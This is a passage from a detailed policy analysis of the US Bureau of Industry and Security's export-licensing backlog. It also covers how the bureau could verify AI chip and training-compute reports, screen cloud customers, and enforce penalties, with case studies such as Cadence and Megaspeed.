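Critics often blame the queue on the loss of staff. At least 15 licensing officers have left, according to Bloomberg's sources, and so has the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration have changed hands since the start of 2025. In the CSIS survey, companies complained that BIS was slow to assign an officer to an application and had too few people who understood semiconductors.

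The number of applications BIS processed fits this explanation. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left by April 2026. If BIS had replaced none of them, it would have had about 174 people, and 30,500 applications would come to about 175 per person, almost the same as the 2023 figure per position. The remaining staff may have been working at the old rate. But people left gradually and BIS replaced some of them, so the close match is partly coincidence. Departures in 2025 also can't explain why the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

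A policy hold probably explains part of the earlier increase. BIS paused most new licenses for firearms exports to private buyers from October 2023 until the following spring while it reviewed its policy. Firearms account for a large number of applications, and those held through the winter would have raised the average for 2024 once BIS decided them. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the rule that followed required additional documents from firearms exporters. This requirement may have slowed reviews further.

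There is also good evidence that political leaders held decisions in 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and block nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. The regulations give Kessler, as under secretary, a defined role only when an applicant appeals. BIS handles more than 100 licenses a day, so spending five minutes on each would take him more than eight hours. The person familiar with the bureau's work denied the account of Lutnick's role and said the closer control had not caused a backlog.

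Nvidia's H20 chip is a clearer case of a delay that a shortage of licensing officers is unlikely to explain. Nvidia said on 14 July 2025 that the government had assured it of licenses to sell the chip in China, and Lutnick confirmed that sales would go ahead. More than two weeks later, BIS had issued no licenses, according to Reuters' sources, even though these were the most closely watched applications it had. Companies in the CSIS survey similarly said that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from the leadership.

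Some of this is deliberate policy. BIS says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications. It reports that it granted 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. Holding an application can serve the same purpose as denying it, because the goods are not exported. Unlike a denial, a hold doesn't require BIS to give the applicant reasons, and it leaves the applicant with no decision to appeal.

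Applications have also become harder to judge. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for certain advanced chips going to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them, according to the agency. An officer can deny an application quickly under a presumption of denial. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, the officer now has to check, among other things, that shipments of the product to China will be no more than half of those to American customers, and that the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The extra checks could explain long waits for chip licenses in 2026, but the rule came too late to affect the 2025 average.

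BIS points to the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Little's law implies that about 5,200 applications were pending on average. If reviewers did nothing for 43 days and then caught up immediately, the applications already pending would each have been delayed 43 days, and the roughly 3,600 that arrived during the shutdown would have been delayed about half as long on average. Spread across all 30,500 applications, the delay is about 10 days each. The shutdown could therefore explain a noticeable part of the 62 days, but not the pause in February or the backlog that Reuters reported in August.

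Staff shortages and holds probably made each other worse. An experienced officer can prepare a difficult case for a political appointee to decide quickly, and BIS has lost many of those officers. The evidence is consistent with a bureau that still handles routine license applications fairly well but has left many sensitive ones undecided, mostly because its leaders would not or could not decide them.

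### Which delays more money would cure

More money would help most with the staff shortage, and the amount needed may be small. The estimated queue in 2025 was about 2,000 applications longer than it would have been with a 38-day processing time. At 175 applications per person per year, 12 more people could clear 2,000 in a year. BIS budgeted about $308,000 for each new engineer in its 2027 request, so 12 would cost less than $4 million, under 1 percent of the $450 million it asked for. The real cost would be higher because new officers need training and sensitive cases take longer than average, but Congress could easily afford even several times that amount.

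BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026, the person familiar with its work told Bloomberg, but it has not asked for more licensing officers. The ban on fees also prevents BIS from charging applicants for faster service, as some other agencies do.

If applications stall at the under secretary's desk, more funding would do little to speed them up, because additional officers would only send more applications there. Kessler could fix this without new funding by letting career staff decide routine cases, as CSIS recommends. The dispute committees also have to meet. Reuters' sources said that staff had trouble getting approval from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies, and Warren asked in her letter whether the two lower committees were meeting regularly.

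More funding could pay for specialists to handle the harder chip cases, though they would still need a clear policy to apply. A larger appropriation would not prevent a shutdown if Congress passed it late. BIS can also shorten the queue by requiring fewer licenses, as it did in September 2025 when it dropped the requirement for sporting shotguns and optics going to allies.

### What the remote access rule adds

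Foreign data centers that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. If BIS uses all 90 days the law allows, an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could wait until the deadline for an answer. At the 2025 average of 62 days, an operator would have to file by 17 December 2026. If these applications take the 180 days or more that many chip companies report, almost none will be finished in time.

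Two other events could slow the work before then. Another government shutdown after 11 December would shorten a period that is already too short. If the 50 percent ownership rule takes effect in January as planned, companies that sell to newly restricted subsidiaries will have to apply for licenses too, and the same reviewers will probably handle many of them.

No one can reliably estimate how many applications the deadline will produce. There appears to be no public count of foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The number also depends on whether BIS adds unrelated customers together, and on how many operators quietly end a service rather than apply and risk penalties.

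In a hypothetical case where 200 data centers applied, they would add less than 1 percent to a year's applications. But if each application took 40 hours of expert work, the total would be 8,000 hours, or 20 people working full time for the ten weeks between early December and the deadline. The same engineers and semiconductor officers would have to do much of that work, so even this small increase in applications could overwhelm them.

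These applications will also be the first under a new standard, so reviewers will not have the precedents they normally look for. WilmerHale sees a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. Departments that disagreed about the rule may well disagree about the first licenses under it, and each dispute adds at least two weeks if the committees take the full time allowed.

If BIS is slow to decide on a new shipment, the chips stay with the seller. But Chinese customers can presumably keep using chips in existing data centers until the deadline. If BIS had not decided by then, it would have to extend the deadline, overlook the missing licenses, or tell operators to cut off customers whose cases it had not considered.

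The new requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has no end date, so it will bring in applications every year. The National Law Review notes that the four Asian countries were regularly cited among the ten biggest importers of AI chips. But one license can cover many shipments to the same buyer over several years, so a billion dollars' worth of chips might require only one application. Buyers headquartered in the US, including some of the largest cloud companies, are exempt. However, the requirement also covers transfers within a country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so the same servers could require permission more than once as they change hands.

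To estimate the yearly number, BIS would need to know how many non-American companies in the five countries buy these chips and from how many sellers. It could find some of these buyers in American customs records, but many AI servers go directly from factories in Taiwan or elsewhere in Asia to the buyer and never appear there. BIS may therefore learn how many buyers there are only when they apply.

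## Turning reports into findings

A finding is a conclusion about a particular company, supported by enough evidence for an official to act on. For example, BIS might find that a Malaysian data center rents 20 million TPP without a license to a company whose parent is in Beijing. A compute report will rarely establish this by itself. BIS has to combine it with shipping and ownership records, and often with the company's answers to further questions.

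Two 2026 audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General give the best evidence of how well BIS does this kind of work. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* covers goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus, and *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* covers shipments to China and Hong Kong. Both concern end-use checks rather than compute reports, but the specialists who choose those checks have a similar job. They pick a few suspicious transactions out of millions of records, document the evidence and pass it to investigators.

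### Receiving and storing a report

BIS has no single system in which an official could read a compute report next to the records needed to check it. It has the two licensing systems and the classified website that GAO described, and its enforcement staff record leads, cases and end-use checks in a separate system, the Investigative Management System-Redesign (IMS-R).

The format of a report affects how much work BIS has to do before analyzing it. If a seller enters the product, quantity and TPP in separate fields, software can catch simple mistakes immediately, such as an H100 with a TPP of 1,583 instead of 15,832. If the seller sends a letter, an official has to copy the figures. Enforcement specialists already do a lot of copying, because they cannot upload transactions from the export databases into IMS-R.

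BIS also has to protect the reports from theft. Under the September 2024 proposal, a company would describe how it protects its model weights, and that information would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Auditors tested the bureau's defenses with simulated attacks for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025). According to MeriTalk, BIS did not detect the attacks until the auditors deliberately set off alerts, and it then failed to shut the auditors out of its networks. BIS promised in the 2024 proposal to keep companies' answers confidential, but a company that doubts it can do so has a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

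### Missing reports and missing records

Software can easily detect a blank field, but a missing monthly chip report is harder for BIS to notice because the reports are due only after a shipment. A seller that files nothing in March may have shipped nothing or may have broken the rule, and BIS would have to check other evidence of its sales to find out which. The quarterly confirmations in the 2024 proposal on training runs would have avoided this problem for companies that had already filed once.

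BIS has had trouble noticing even its own overdue work. In the China audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 642 checks that BIS had approved between October 2019 and September 2024 on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. It found that 99 were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. IMS-R does not send alerts about overdue checks, so supervisors have to open each record to see its status. The bureau's management learned of the problem from the auditors.

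BIS objected to the auditors' conclusion that it had not adequately enforced the China controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. But it agreed to monitor the checks more closely. It has no plans to add automatic alerts to IMS-R, because it intends to overhaul all its information systems. Until that overhaul is finished, officials may need a separate list to track which compute reports are late.

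The records that exist are often incomplete. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that IMS-R lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of them. Specialists had stored some of this material elsewhere and could produce it when asked. For seven checks, they could not find any supporting documents, including the officer's report of the visit. If BIS kept compute reports this way, it could lose the evidence behind a finding when the employee who collected it left.

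### Matching companies and their owners

Next, an analyst has to identify the companies a report is about. A Chinese company may have one name in Chinese characters, several spellings of it in the Latin alphabet and an unrelated English brand name. An address or registration number can show that two names belong to the same company, but only if the form has a field for it.

Ownership is harder because the analyst needs different facts about it for different BIS rules. The remote access rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, while the 50 percent rule depends on what share of the customer is owned by listed parties. Suppose two listed Chinese companies each own 25 percent of a Singapore cloud customer that has no parent. The 50 percent rule would restrict sales to the customer, but the customer would apparently not count as a Chinese company under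 the remote access rule.

Restrictions under the 50 percent rule also pass down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a cloud customer, the rule restricts both the holding company and the customer, even though the listed company's economic share of the customer is only 25 percent. An analyst who checked only the customer's direct shareholders would find an unlisted holding company and might miss the restriction.

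Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, an exporter that cannot determine who owns a buyer must find out or apply for a license, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains. BIS could then receive applications from exporters who have already searched the obvious sources and found nothing. Commercial databases combine company registers from many countries and can save an analyst days of work, but they are weakest where registers do not publish owners. In those cases, BIS may have to rely on intelligence or a foreign government.

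### Comparing reports with shipping records and licenses

American exporters file the details of most controlled shipments in the Automated Export System, a government database. An analyst could compare these filings with the monthly chip reports. If a seller reported 2,000 chips for a data center in Johor but its export filings showed 2,500, the analyst could ask the seller about the other 500. The analyst could also compare the reports with licenses, since a buyer should not receive more chips than its license allows. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan may have no American export filing, so a missing filing would not be evidence of a violation in those cases.

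BIS's specialists make comparisons like these mostly by hand. According to the Russia audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, they search millions of shipping records and track the suspicious ones in spreadsheets. IMS-R cannot combine data from several sources. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export systems, so experienced colleagues extract the data and send it to them.

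These problems are old. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BXA Needs to Strengthen Its ECASS Modernization Efforts To Ensure Long-Term Success* (2002) urged BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, to improve its plans for a new licensing system. Twenty years later, CSIS wrote that chronic underfunding had left the bureau's technology "in a dreadful state", according to Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022).

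CSIS proposed automatically comparing export filings with BIS's internal records, classified intelligence and public sources. It suggested spending $25 million a year on modernization, as ExecutiveGov reported. That is about seven times the $3.5 million BIS requested for this purpose in 2025, but only about 6 percent of its 2027 budget request. BIS told the inspector general in March 2026 that it was already working on automated tools, "pending available funding".

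Security, as well as money, makes it hard to compare chip reports with classified information. Software can copy an unclassified chip report onto a classified network fairly easily, but someone must remove anything secret from the result before it can be moved back. BIS would probably have to do the full comparison on the classified network and give cleared analysts access to it there.

### Deciding which reports to examine first

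BIS will not be able to investigate every discrepancy, so it needs a consistent way to rank them. For the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose the end-use checks. None had carried out a formal risk assessment. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. Most did not say whether they used the bureau's guide to high-priority targets, and one was unfamiliar with it.

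The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General had found similar inconsistencies in 2020. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data in IMS-R and gave specialists no consistent way to choose a target.

As evidence that it chooses its checks well, BIS pointed out that nearly 20 percent of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 did not end favorably. However, officers found signs of a violation in only 38 checks, or about 6 percent of the total. They could not complete the other 94 that did not end favorably, for example because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address. These results are useful, but BIS would also have to check some randomly chosen shipments to learn how much better than chance its specialists choose.

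Compute reports would be easier to rank than general shipping records because they include a measure of size. BIS could start with the largest amounts of TPP, then give priority to companies that have unknown owners, were founded recently or reported figures that disagree with shipping records. It could change these priorities as it learned which warning signs indicated real violations, but to do so it would need to record the outcome of each inquiry, including those that found nothing wrong.

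### Follow-up questions and referrals

Once BIS has a suspicious report, the easiest next step is usually to question the company. An official can start by asking the seller for its records of the data center's customer checks. If the answer is inadequate, BIS can send someone to the site. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, though it has since added officers.

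An officer visiting a data center can count the servers but cannot see who is using them. The officer needs contracts, bills and records of which accounts ran jobs on the chips to identify the users. A traditional check of whether the goods are still in the building could therefore give a favorable result for a data center that rents all its chips to a Chinese developer.

BIS has often failed to act on the results of its checks. Specialists must put companies on an internal watch list after an unfavorable or unverified check, so that licensing staff examine future applications more closely. Of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia audit, only 26 led to a timely listing, while 23 led to a listing after more than a year and 15 led to none. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS partly blamed the heavy workload that followed its sanctions on Russia. Specialists also failed to open an investigative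 lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks.

The agents who receive these leads already had an average of 19 each in addition to their cases, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request*. If analysts forward every unexplained discrepancy, agents will probably leave most of them unread. A referral is much more useful if it identifies the customer's parent company and includes the rental contract and an engineer's calculation of the TPP. An agent can then decide quickly whether to open a case.

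### Checking a report about a training run

Although BIS has not adopted its 2024 proposal on training runs, it is useful to see how an expert would check such a report. Most of the work rests on a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each roughly a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

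Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations, just below the proposed reporting threshold of 10^26. The same model would cross the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so a developer that used that many could avoid reporting by understating its data by only 4 percent.

An expert would first ask what the company had counted. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take a tenth as many operations. The company might also have left out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error. If these added 10 percent to the original figure, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26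 operations, above the threshold.

The expert could then make a second estimate from the hardware:

training operations ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the developer achieved 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 chips would need about 93 days to perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer said it had used them for 200 days, the expert would have good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

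The hardware estimate is too rough to settle a case this close to the threshold. If the developer achieved 35 percent of peak speed instead, the same chips would perform 8.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at 45 percent they would perform 1.08 × 10^26. An expert could probably detect a twofold error in a report, but would need the company's detailed logs to detect a 5 percent error.

The following table shows which declared figures BIS could check against other evidence and where it would depend on the company.

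| Declared figure | Possible check | What BIS would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Sellers' records, imports, the site's electricity supply | How many chips worked on this run |
| Start and end dates | Electricity use, the model's release date | Whether earlier runs contributed to the model |
| Parameters | The model file, if the developer publishes it | The figure for an unpublished model |
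| Training tokens | Consistency with the hardware and dates | The exact number |
| Total operations | The two formulas | Differences too small for the formulas to detect |
| Safety test results | Repeating the tests, if BIS has access to the model | Tests that the company ran but did not report |

BIS could check some of what companies report. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, according to the proposal in the Federal Register. If a report looked wrong, BIS could use those powers to obtain training logs, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the logs were genuine and complete.

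The workload would be small. Suppose BIS received 36 reports a quarter, enough for two or three training runs or clusters from each of the 15 companies it expected to file. At 40 hours per report, the work would take 1,440 hours, or three or four experts each working 440 hours a quarter. Even at 100 hours per report, eight or nine would be enough.

### Screening a million cloud customers

Screening cloud customers is a very different task because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that BIS screened 1,000,000 customer accounts, 1,000 of which were illicit, and that its software flagged 90 percent of the illicit accounts and 5 percent of the others.

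The software would flag 900 of the 1,000 illicit accounts, but it would also flag 5 percent of the 999,000 legitimate ones, or 49,950. Fewer than 2 percent of the 50,850 flags would be correct. If an analyst spent eight hours on each flag, the work would take 406,800 hours a year. At 1,760 working hours per person, BIS would need about 231 full-time analysts, almost as many as the 247 positions in its whole enforcement unit in fiscal year 2024.

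The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Full-time analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,850 | 900 | 1.8% | 231 |
| 1 in 10,000 accounts is illicit | 50,085 | 90 | 0.2% | 228 |
| 1 in 100 accounts is illicit | 58,500 | 9,000 | 15% | 266 |
| Software flags 99% of illicit accounts | 50,940 | 990 | 1.9% | 232 |
| Software flags 1% of legitimate accounts | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% | 50 |
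| Software flags 0.1% of legitimate accounts | 1,899 | 900 | 47% | 9 |
| Each flag takes one hour | 50,850 | 900 | 1.8% | 29 |
| BIS screens only 10,000 accounts | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 2 |

The number of illicit customers makes little difference to the workload, because analysts would spend nearly all their time on legitimate ones. BIS could cut the workload far more by reducing false flags or screening fewer accounts.

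It could do the latter by looking only at customers who rent a lot of compute. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting enough H100s to reach 12,000,000 TPP would cost more than $13 million a year, and relatively few customers spend that much. A Chinese developer could divide its rental among many small accounts, but it would have to connect them to train one large model efficiently, and providers might be able to detect those connections.

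Under the January 2024 cloud proposal, providers would have done this screening at their own expense. BIS would have faced the full workload only if it had collected the customer lists itself. But the 900 correct flags alone would still give each of its about 150 agents six more leads a year.

### How much work automation could save

CSIS estimated in 2022 that relatively modest investments in new technology could make BIS's analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, according to Nextgov. In the screening example, this would reduce the number of analysts needed from 231 to between 23 and 46. The estimate is plausible for analysts who search spreadsheets by hand, but it was a forecast, and BIS has published no measurement that confirms it.

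The saving depends on how an analyst spends the eight hours. Suppose five go to collecting and matching records and three to judging the evidence and writing it up. If software cut the time for collecting and matching by 90 percent, each flag would still take 3.5 hours, and BIS would need about 101 analysts. If better data also reduced false flags from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would need about 22. A language model can help save time and reduce false flags, since it can read Chinese company records, summarize a customer's ownership and explain why a match is probably false.

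Evidence from government offices is more modest. In a trial reported by the UK's Government Digital Service in 2025, civil servants estimated that a Microsoft AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. A smaller trial at the UK Department for Business and Trade, also published in 2025, did not find firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024 and covered ordinary office work such as drafting emails. Today's AI systems are far more capable, and a tool built for ownership research would probably save much more time, so these results are a poor guide to how much BIS could save. They do suggest that BIS should measure the savings before budgeting for them.

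BIS would also have to measure how often an AI system wrongly cleared an illicit customer. Testing it on old cases with known outcomes would be less useful because of the documents missing from IMS-R, but analysts could recheck a random sample of the customers it had cleared. Suppose AI dismissed 45,000 of the 50,850 flags, and analysts rechecked 500 and found no mistakes. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. AI would then have cleared up to 270 illicit customers, nearly a third of all those the software had correctly flagged. To lower that limit to 90 customers, analysts would have to recheck about 1,500 without finding a mistake, which would take seven people a year at eight hours per customer.

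## Enforcement: turning findings into penalties and restrictions

When BIS responds to a finding, harsher measures usually require more proof and more time, though the Entity List is an important exception. In the previous section's example, a Malaysian data center rents chips to a Beijing company without a license. BIS could send the data center a warning letter within weeks, or help the Justice Department bring criminal charges that might take until 2031 to resolve.

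### The tools and the proof they require

The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report gives the number of times it used each tool in fiscal year 2025.

| Tool | What BIS needs | Effect | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | A reason to look | An officer visits the recipient | 1,840 |
| Warning letter | Belief that a violation occurred | No penalty | 455 |
| Detention or seizure | Suspicion about a particular shipment | The goods do not leave | 705 detentions, 232 seizures |
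| Temporary denial order | Evidence that a violation is imminent | A ban on dealing in US-controlled items, for up to a year | 13 |
| Denial order after a conviction | A conviction in court | The same ban, for up to ten years | 29 |
| Administrative fine | Proof that a violation more likely than not occurred | A payment, often with audits | 10 |
| Entity List addition | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A license requirement, usually with denial presumed | 142 |
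| Criminal case | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was willful | Prison, fines and forfeitures | 65 convictions |

End-use checks take the least effort. BIS recorded 2,988 of them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined. If its 12 officials abroad carried out 88 percent of these, the overseas share in 2025, each did about 110 a year, or roughly two a week.

A check has little effect if nobody acts on the result. When an officer cannot confirm that a company is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which places extra restrictions on exporters selling to it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that only 8 of 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus had led to a listing. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies after another 19 checks. In one case, a company had ignored the request for a visit and had no office in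 Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended listing the company, but no one did, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

Administrative cases usually end in a settlement. If a company refuses to settle, BIS has to prove its case to an administrative law judge. For the basic offense of exporting without a license, it doesn't have to show that the company knew it was breaking the law. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, considers these limits too low to deter companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

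Fines also work poorly against many of the companies that compute reports will concern. A foreign data center company with no American assets could refuse to pay. BIS has more power over the company's future supply of chips, which it can cut off by issuing a denial order or adding the company to the Entity List.

Peters's office can issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the company first. An order lasts 180 days, but since 2023 BIS has been able to renew one for up to a year against a party that keeps breaking the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement actions see record penalties, tougher policies*. Ten of the 13 orders in the table were renewals, nearly all against Russian airlines. Another only corrected an address, so BIS issued only two orders against new targets that year.

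The Entity List combines a low standard of proof with a severe effect. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a company by majority vote, without a trial. Once an analyst has put together a good file, the remaining work is mostly getting other departments to agree and publishing a rule. This makes the list the most practical response to a finding about a foreign cloud company, if senior officials are willing to use it.

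### How long a case takes

BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The auditors had planned to assess how BIS punished violations involving Russia and Belarus, but they dropped that part of the audit because BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it opened in the two years they studied. The low number is weak evidence about BIS's performance, since few of those cases could have been finished so soon.

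The usual federal deadline for seeking a civil penalty is five years after the violation. BIS can ask a company to extend it, and companies that hope to settle often agree, but uncooperative companies have less reason to. If BIS leaves a compute report unread for a year, it may lose a fifth of the time it has to bring a case.

Slow cases also accumulate. If compute reports led BIS to open 50 cases a year and each took four and a half years, BIS would eventually have about 225 open at once. Those cases would occupy nine field agents at the current load of roughly 25 cases each, or 22 or 23 agents at 10 cases each, which BIS gives as the upper end for comparable agencies.

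A fine based on one of the first monthly chip reports might not come until 2031. By then, a Chinese developer could have trained several generations of models on the chips. To stop the training, BIS would need to use its faster tools while the case was still open.

### Enforcement from 2022 to 2025

BIS counts some things differently from year to year, and the table below mixes fiscal and calendar years. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

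| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,479 | 1,509 | More than 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Administrative penalties | – | At least $300 million | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | – | – | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | – | – | 112 | 162 |
| Additions to the Entity List | – | 465 | – | 142 |

The 2024 figure for end-use checks comes from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The 2022 figure is the auditors' two-year total minus GAO's count for 2023.

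The $300 million in 2023 was a single penalty against the disk drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei. Matthew Axelrod, who led enforcement at the time, also claimed records for convictions, months of imprisonment, temporary denial orders and end-use checks, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2024).

Enforcement before 2025 looks much less weak if the comparison starts in 2023. BIS imposed almost three times as much in administrative penalties on Seagate alone that year as it did on all companies in 2025.

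### Kessler's totals and the cases behind them

Kessler told Congress that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Both totals match the combined administrative and criminal amounts in BIS's annual report. The report also lists individual cases for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, so readers can check where most of the money came from.

The ten administrative fines add up to $108,070,105, which matches the Bureau of Industry and Security's total for the fiscal year. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, was fined $95.3 million, 88 percent of the total. The other nine fines add up to about $12.8 million, and the median of all ten is about $1.1 million.

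BIS also gives $108 million as the total for calendar year 2025, but four of the ten fines, worth about $4.4 million, date from the last three months of 2024. The difference is too small to matter much. BIS may have imposed about the same amount in the last three months of 2025, or may have used the fiscal-year figure for the calendar year.

The criminal totals are just as concentrated. Cadence's $78.5 million criminal fine made up 93 percent of all criminal fines in the fiscal year. John Walker had to forfeit $70.2 million, 86 percent of all forfeitures, in a case about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. His offenses included aircraft fraud and employing mechanics without certificates. The company in that case, Hansen Helicopters, paid another $4.9 million.

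Together, the Cadence and helicopter cases produced about $249 million, or 89 percent of the fiscal year's $279 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution. Both also ended in calendar year 2025, so they make up at least 77 percent of Kessler's $324 million.

That total also overstates what companies paid. BIS suspended half of Cadence's administrative penalty until the company paid its criminal penalty, and presumably will not collect that half afterward. JD Supra's *Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement* puts Cadence's combined payments at $140 million, about $34 million less than the sum of the two penalties in BIS's tables.

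Kessler also said in July 2026 that BIS had already doubled its 2025 total for administrative penalties. A $252 million settlement in February with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, was enough on its own to do that. Kessler also cited a $36 million settlement with Bosch, the German engineering company. Together, the two cases total $288 million, more than two and a half times the 2025 total.

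Kessler's figures are accurate enough as sums, but they are a poor measure of how many cases BIS can handle. Without the Cadence and helicopter cases, the 2025 total would be about $75 million at most. That would still be well above the 2024 total, but one more large settlement could easily have doubled the 2025 figure.

### How the large cases began

Cadence sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and used the name Central South CAD Center. BIS charged 61 violations and said Cadence knew, or had reason to know, what it was doing. Software that only compared names with the Entity List would have missed this customer. Investigators needed Cadence's internal records, and BIS subpoenaed the company in February 2021, according to what Cadence told investors. Cadence settled in July 2025, almost four and a half years later.

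Applied Materials disclosed that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had subpoenaed it in August 2022 about shipments to customers in China. Three and a half years later, it settled with BIS for $252 million, which BIS said was the legal maximum. If BIS applied the limit of twice the value of the transactions, the illegal sales were worth about $126 million.

In the Bosch case, microelectronics and automotive software reached a company on the Entity List. Kessler did not tell Congress how BIS discovered the violation or how long the investigation took.

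A subpoena shows when investigators asked for records, but not what first made them suspicious, so the Cadence and Applied cases are weak evidence on whether BIS finds violations through routine filings. They do show that BIS needs much more than a filing to finish a large case.

Some cases begin with a report from the company that broke the rules. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries told BIS that it had shipped $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It paid $500,000, or about 3 percent of the wafers' value, while Cadence's administrative penalty was about 210 percent of the value of its exports. To encourage disclosure, BIS raises penalties for companies that decide not to report a significant violation and, since 2023, has offered future leniency to those that report other companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

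A false filing can also be a violation in itself. BIS accused the exporter M&M Wireless of undervaluing its exports and failing to keep proper records. The company accepted a suspended three-year ban and had to complete training. A false compute report may be the easiest kind of violation to prove. If a seller reported 2,000 chips but its invoices showed 2,500, BIS could charge it over the false report without proving where the other 500 had gone.

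### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is the closest BIS has come to a test case for remote computing. The Singapore company began in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* puts the company's purchases of Nvidia servers at up to $13 billion.

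Even the lower figure would be enough to buy about 130,000 H100-class chips, assuming $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server. That is more than 170 times the number at which the remote access rule now requires a license.

Megaspeed was building data centers in Southeast Asia for customers including Alibaba. This was legal under the usual reading of the rules at the time, as RedState's *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) explains. Investigators wanted to know whether some of the chips had physically gone to China.

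Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring", according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. This could mean that analysts found the company in trade records, as BIS would hope to do with compute reports. But the departments did not identify any records or describe the suspicious activity in the statement.

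Agents requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. A month later, they visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month as the visit.

In August 2025, Nvidia asked to meet one of the agents, who declined. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, replied that he had understood from Kessler that the company could talk to the agents. The agents forwarded the emails to Kessler, and he told them to handle the case by the book, a Commerce official said. The Justice Department later took over and asked the Commerce agents to pause their work, according to RedState.

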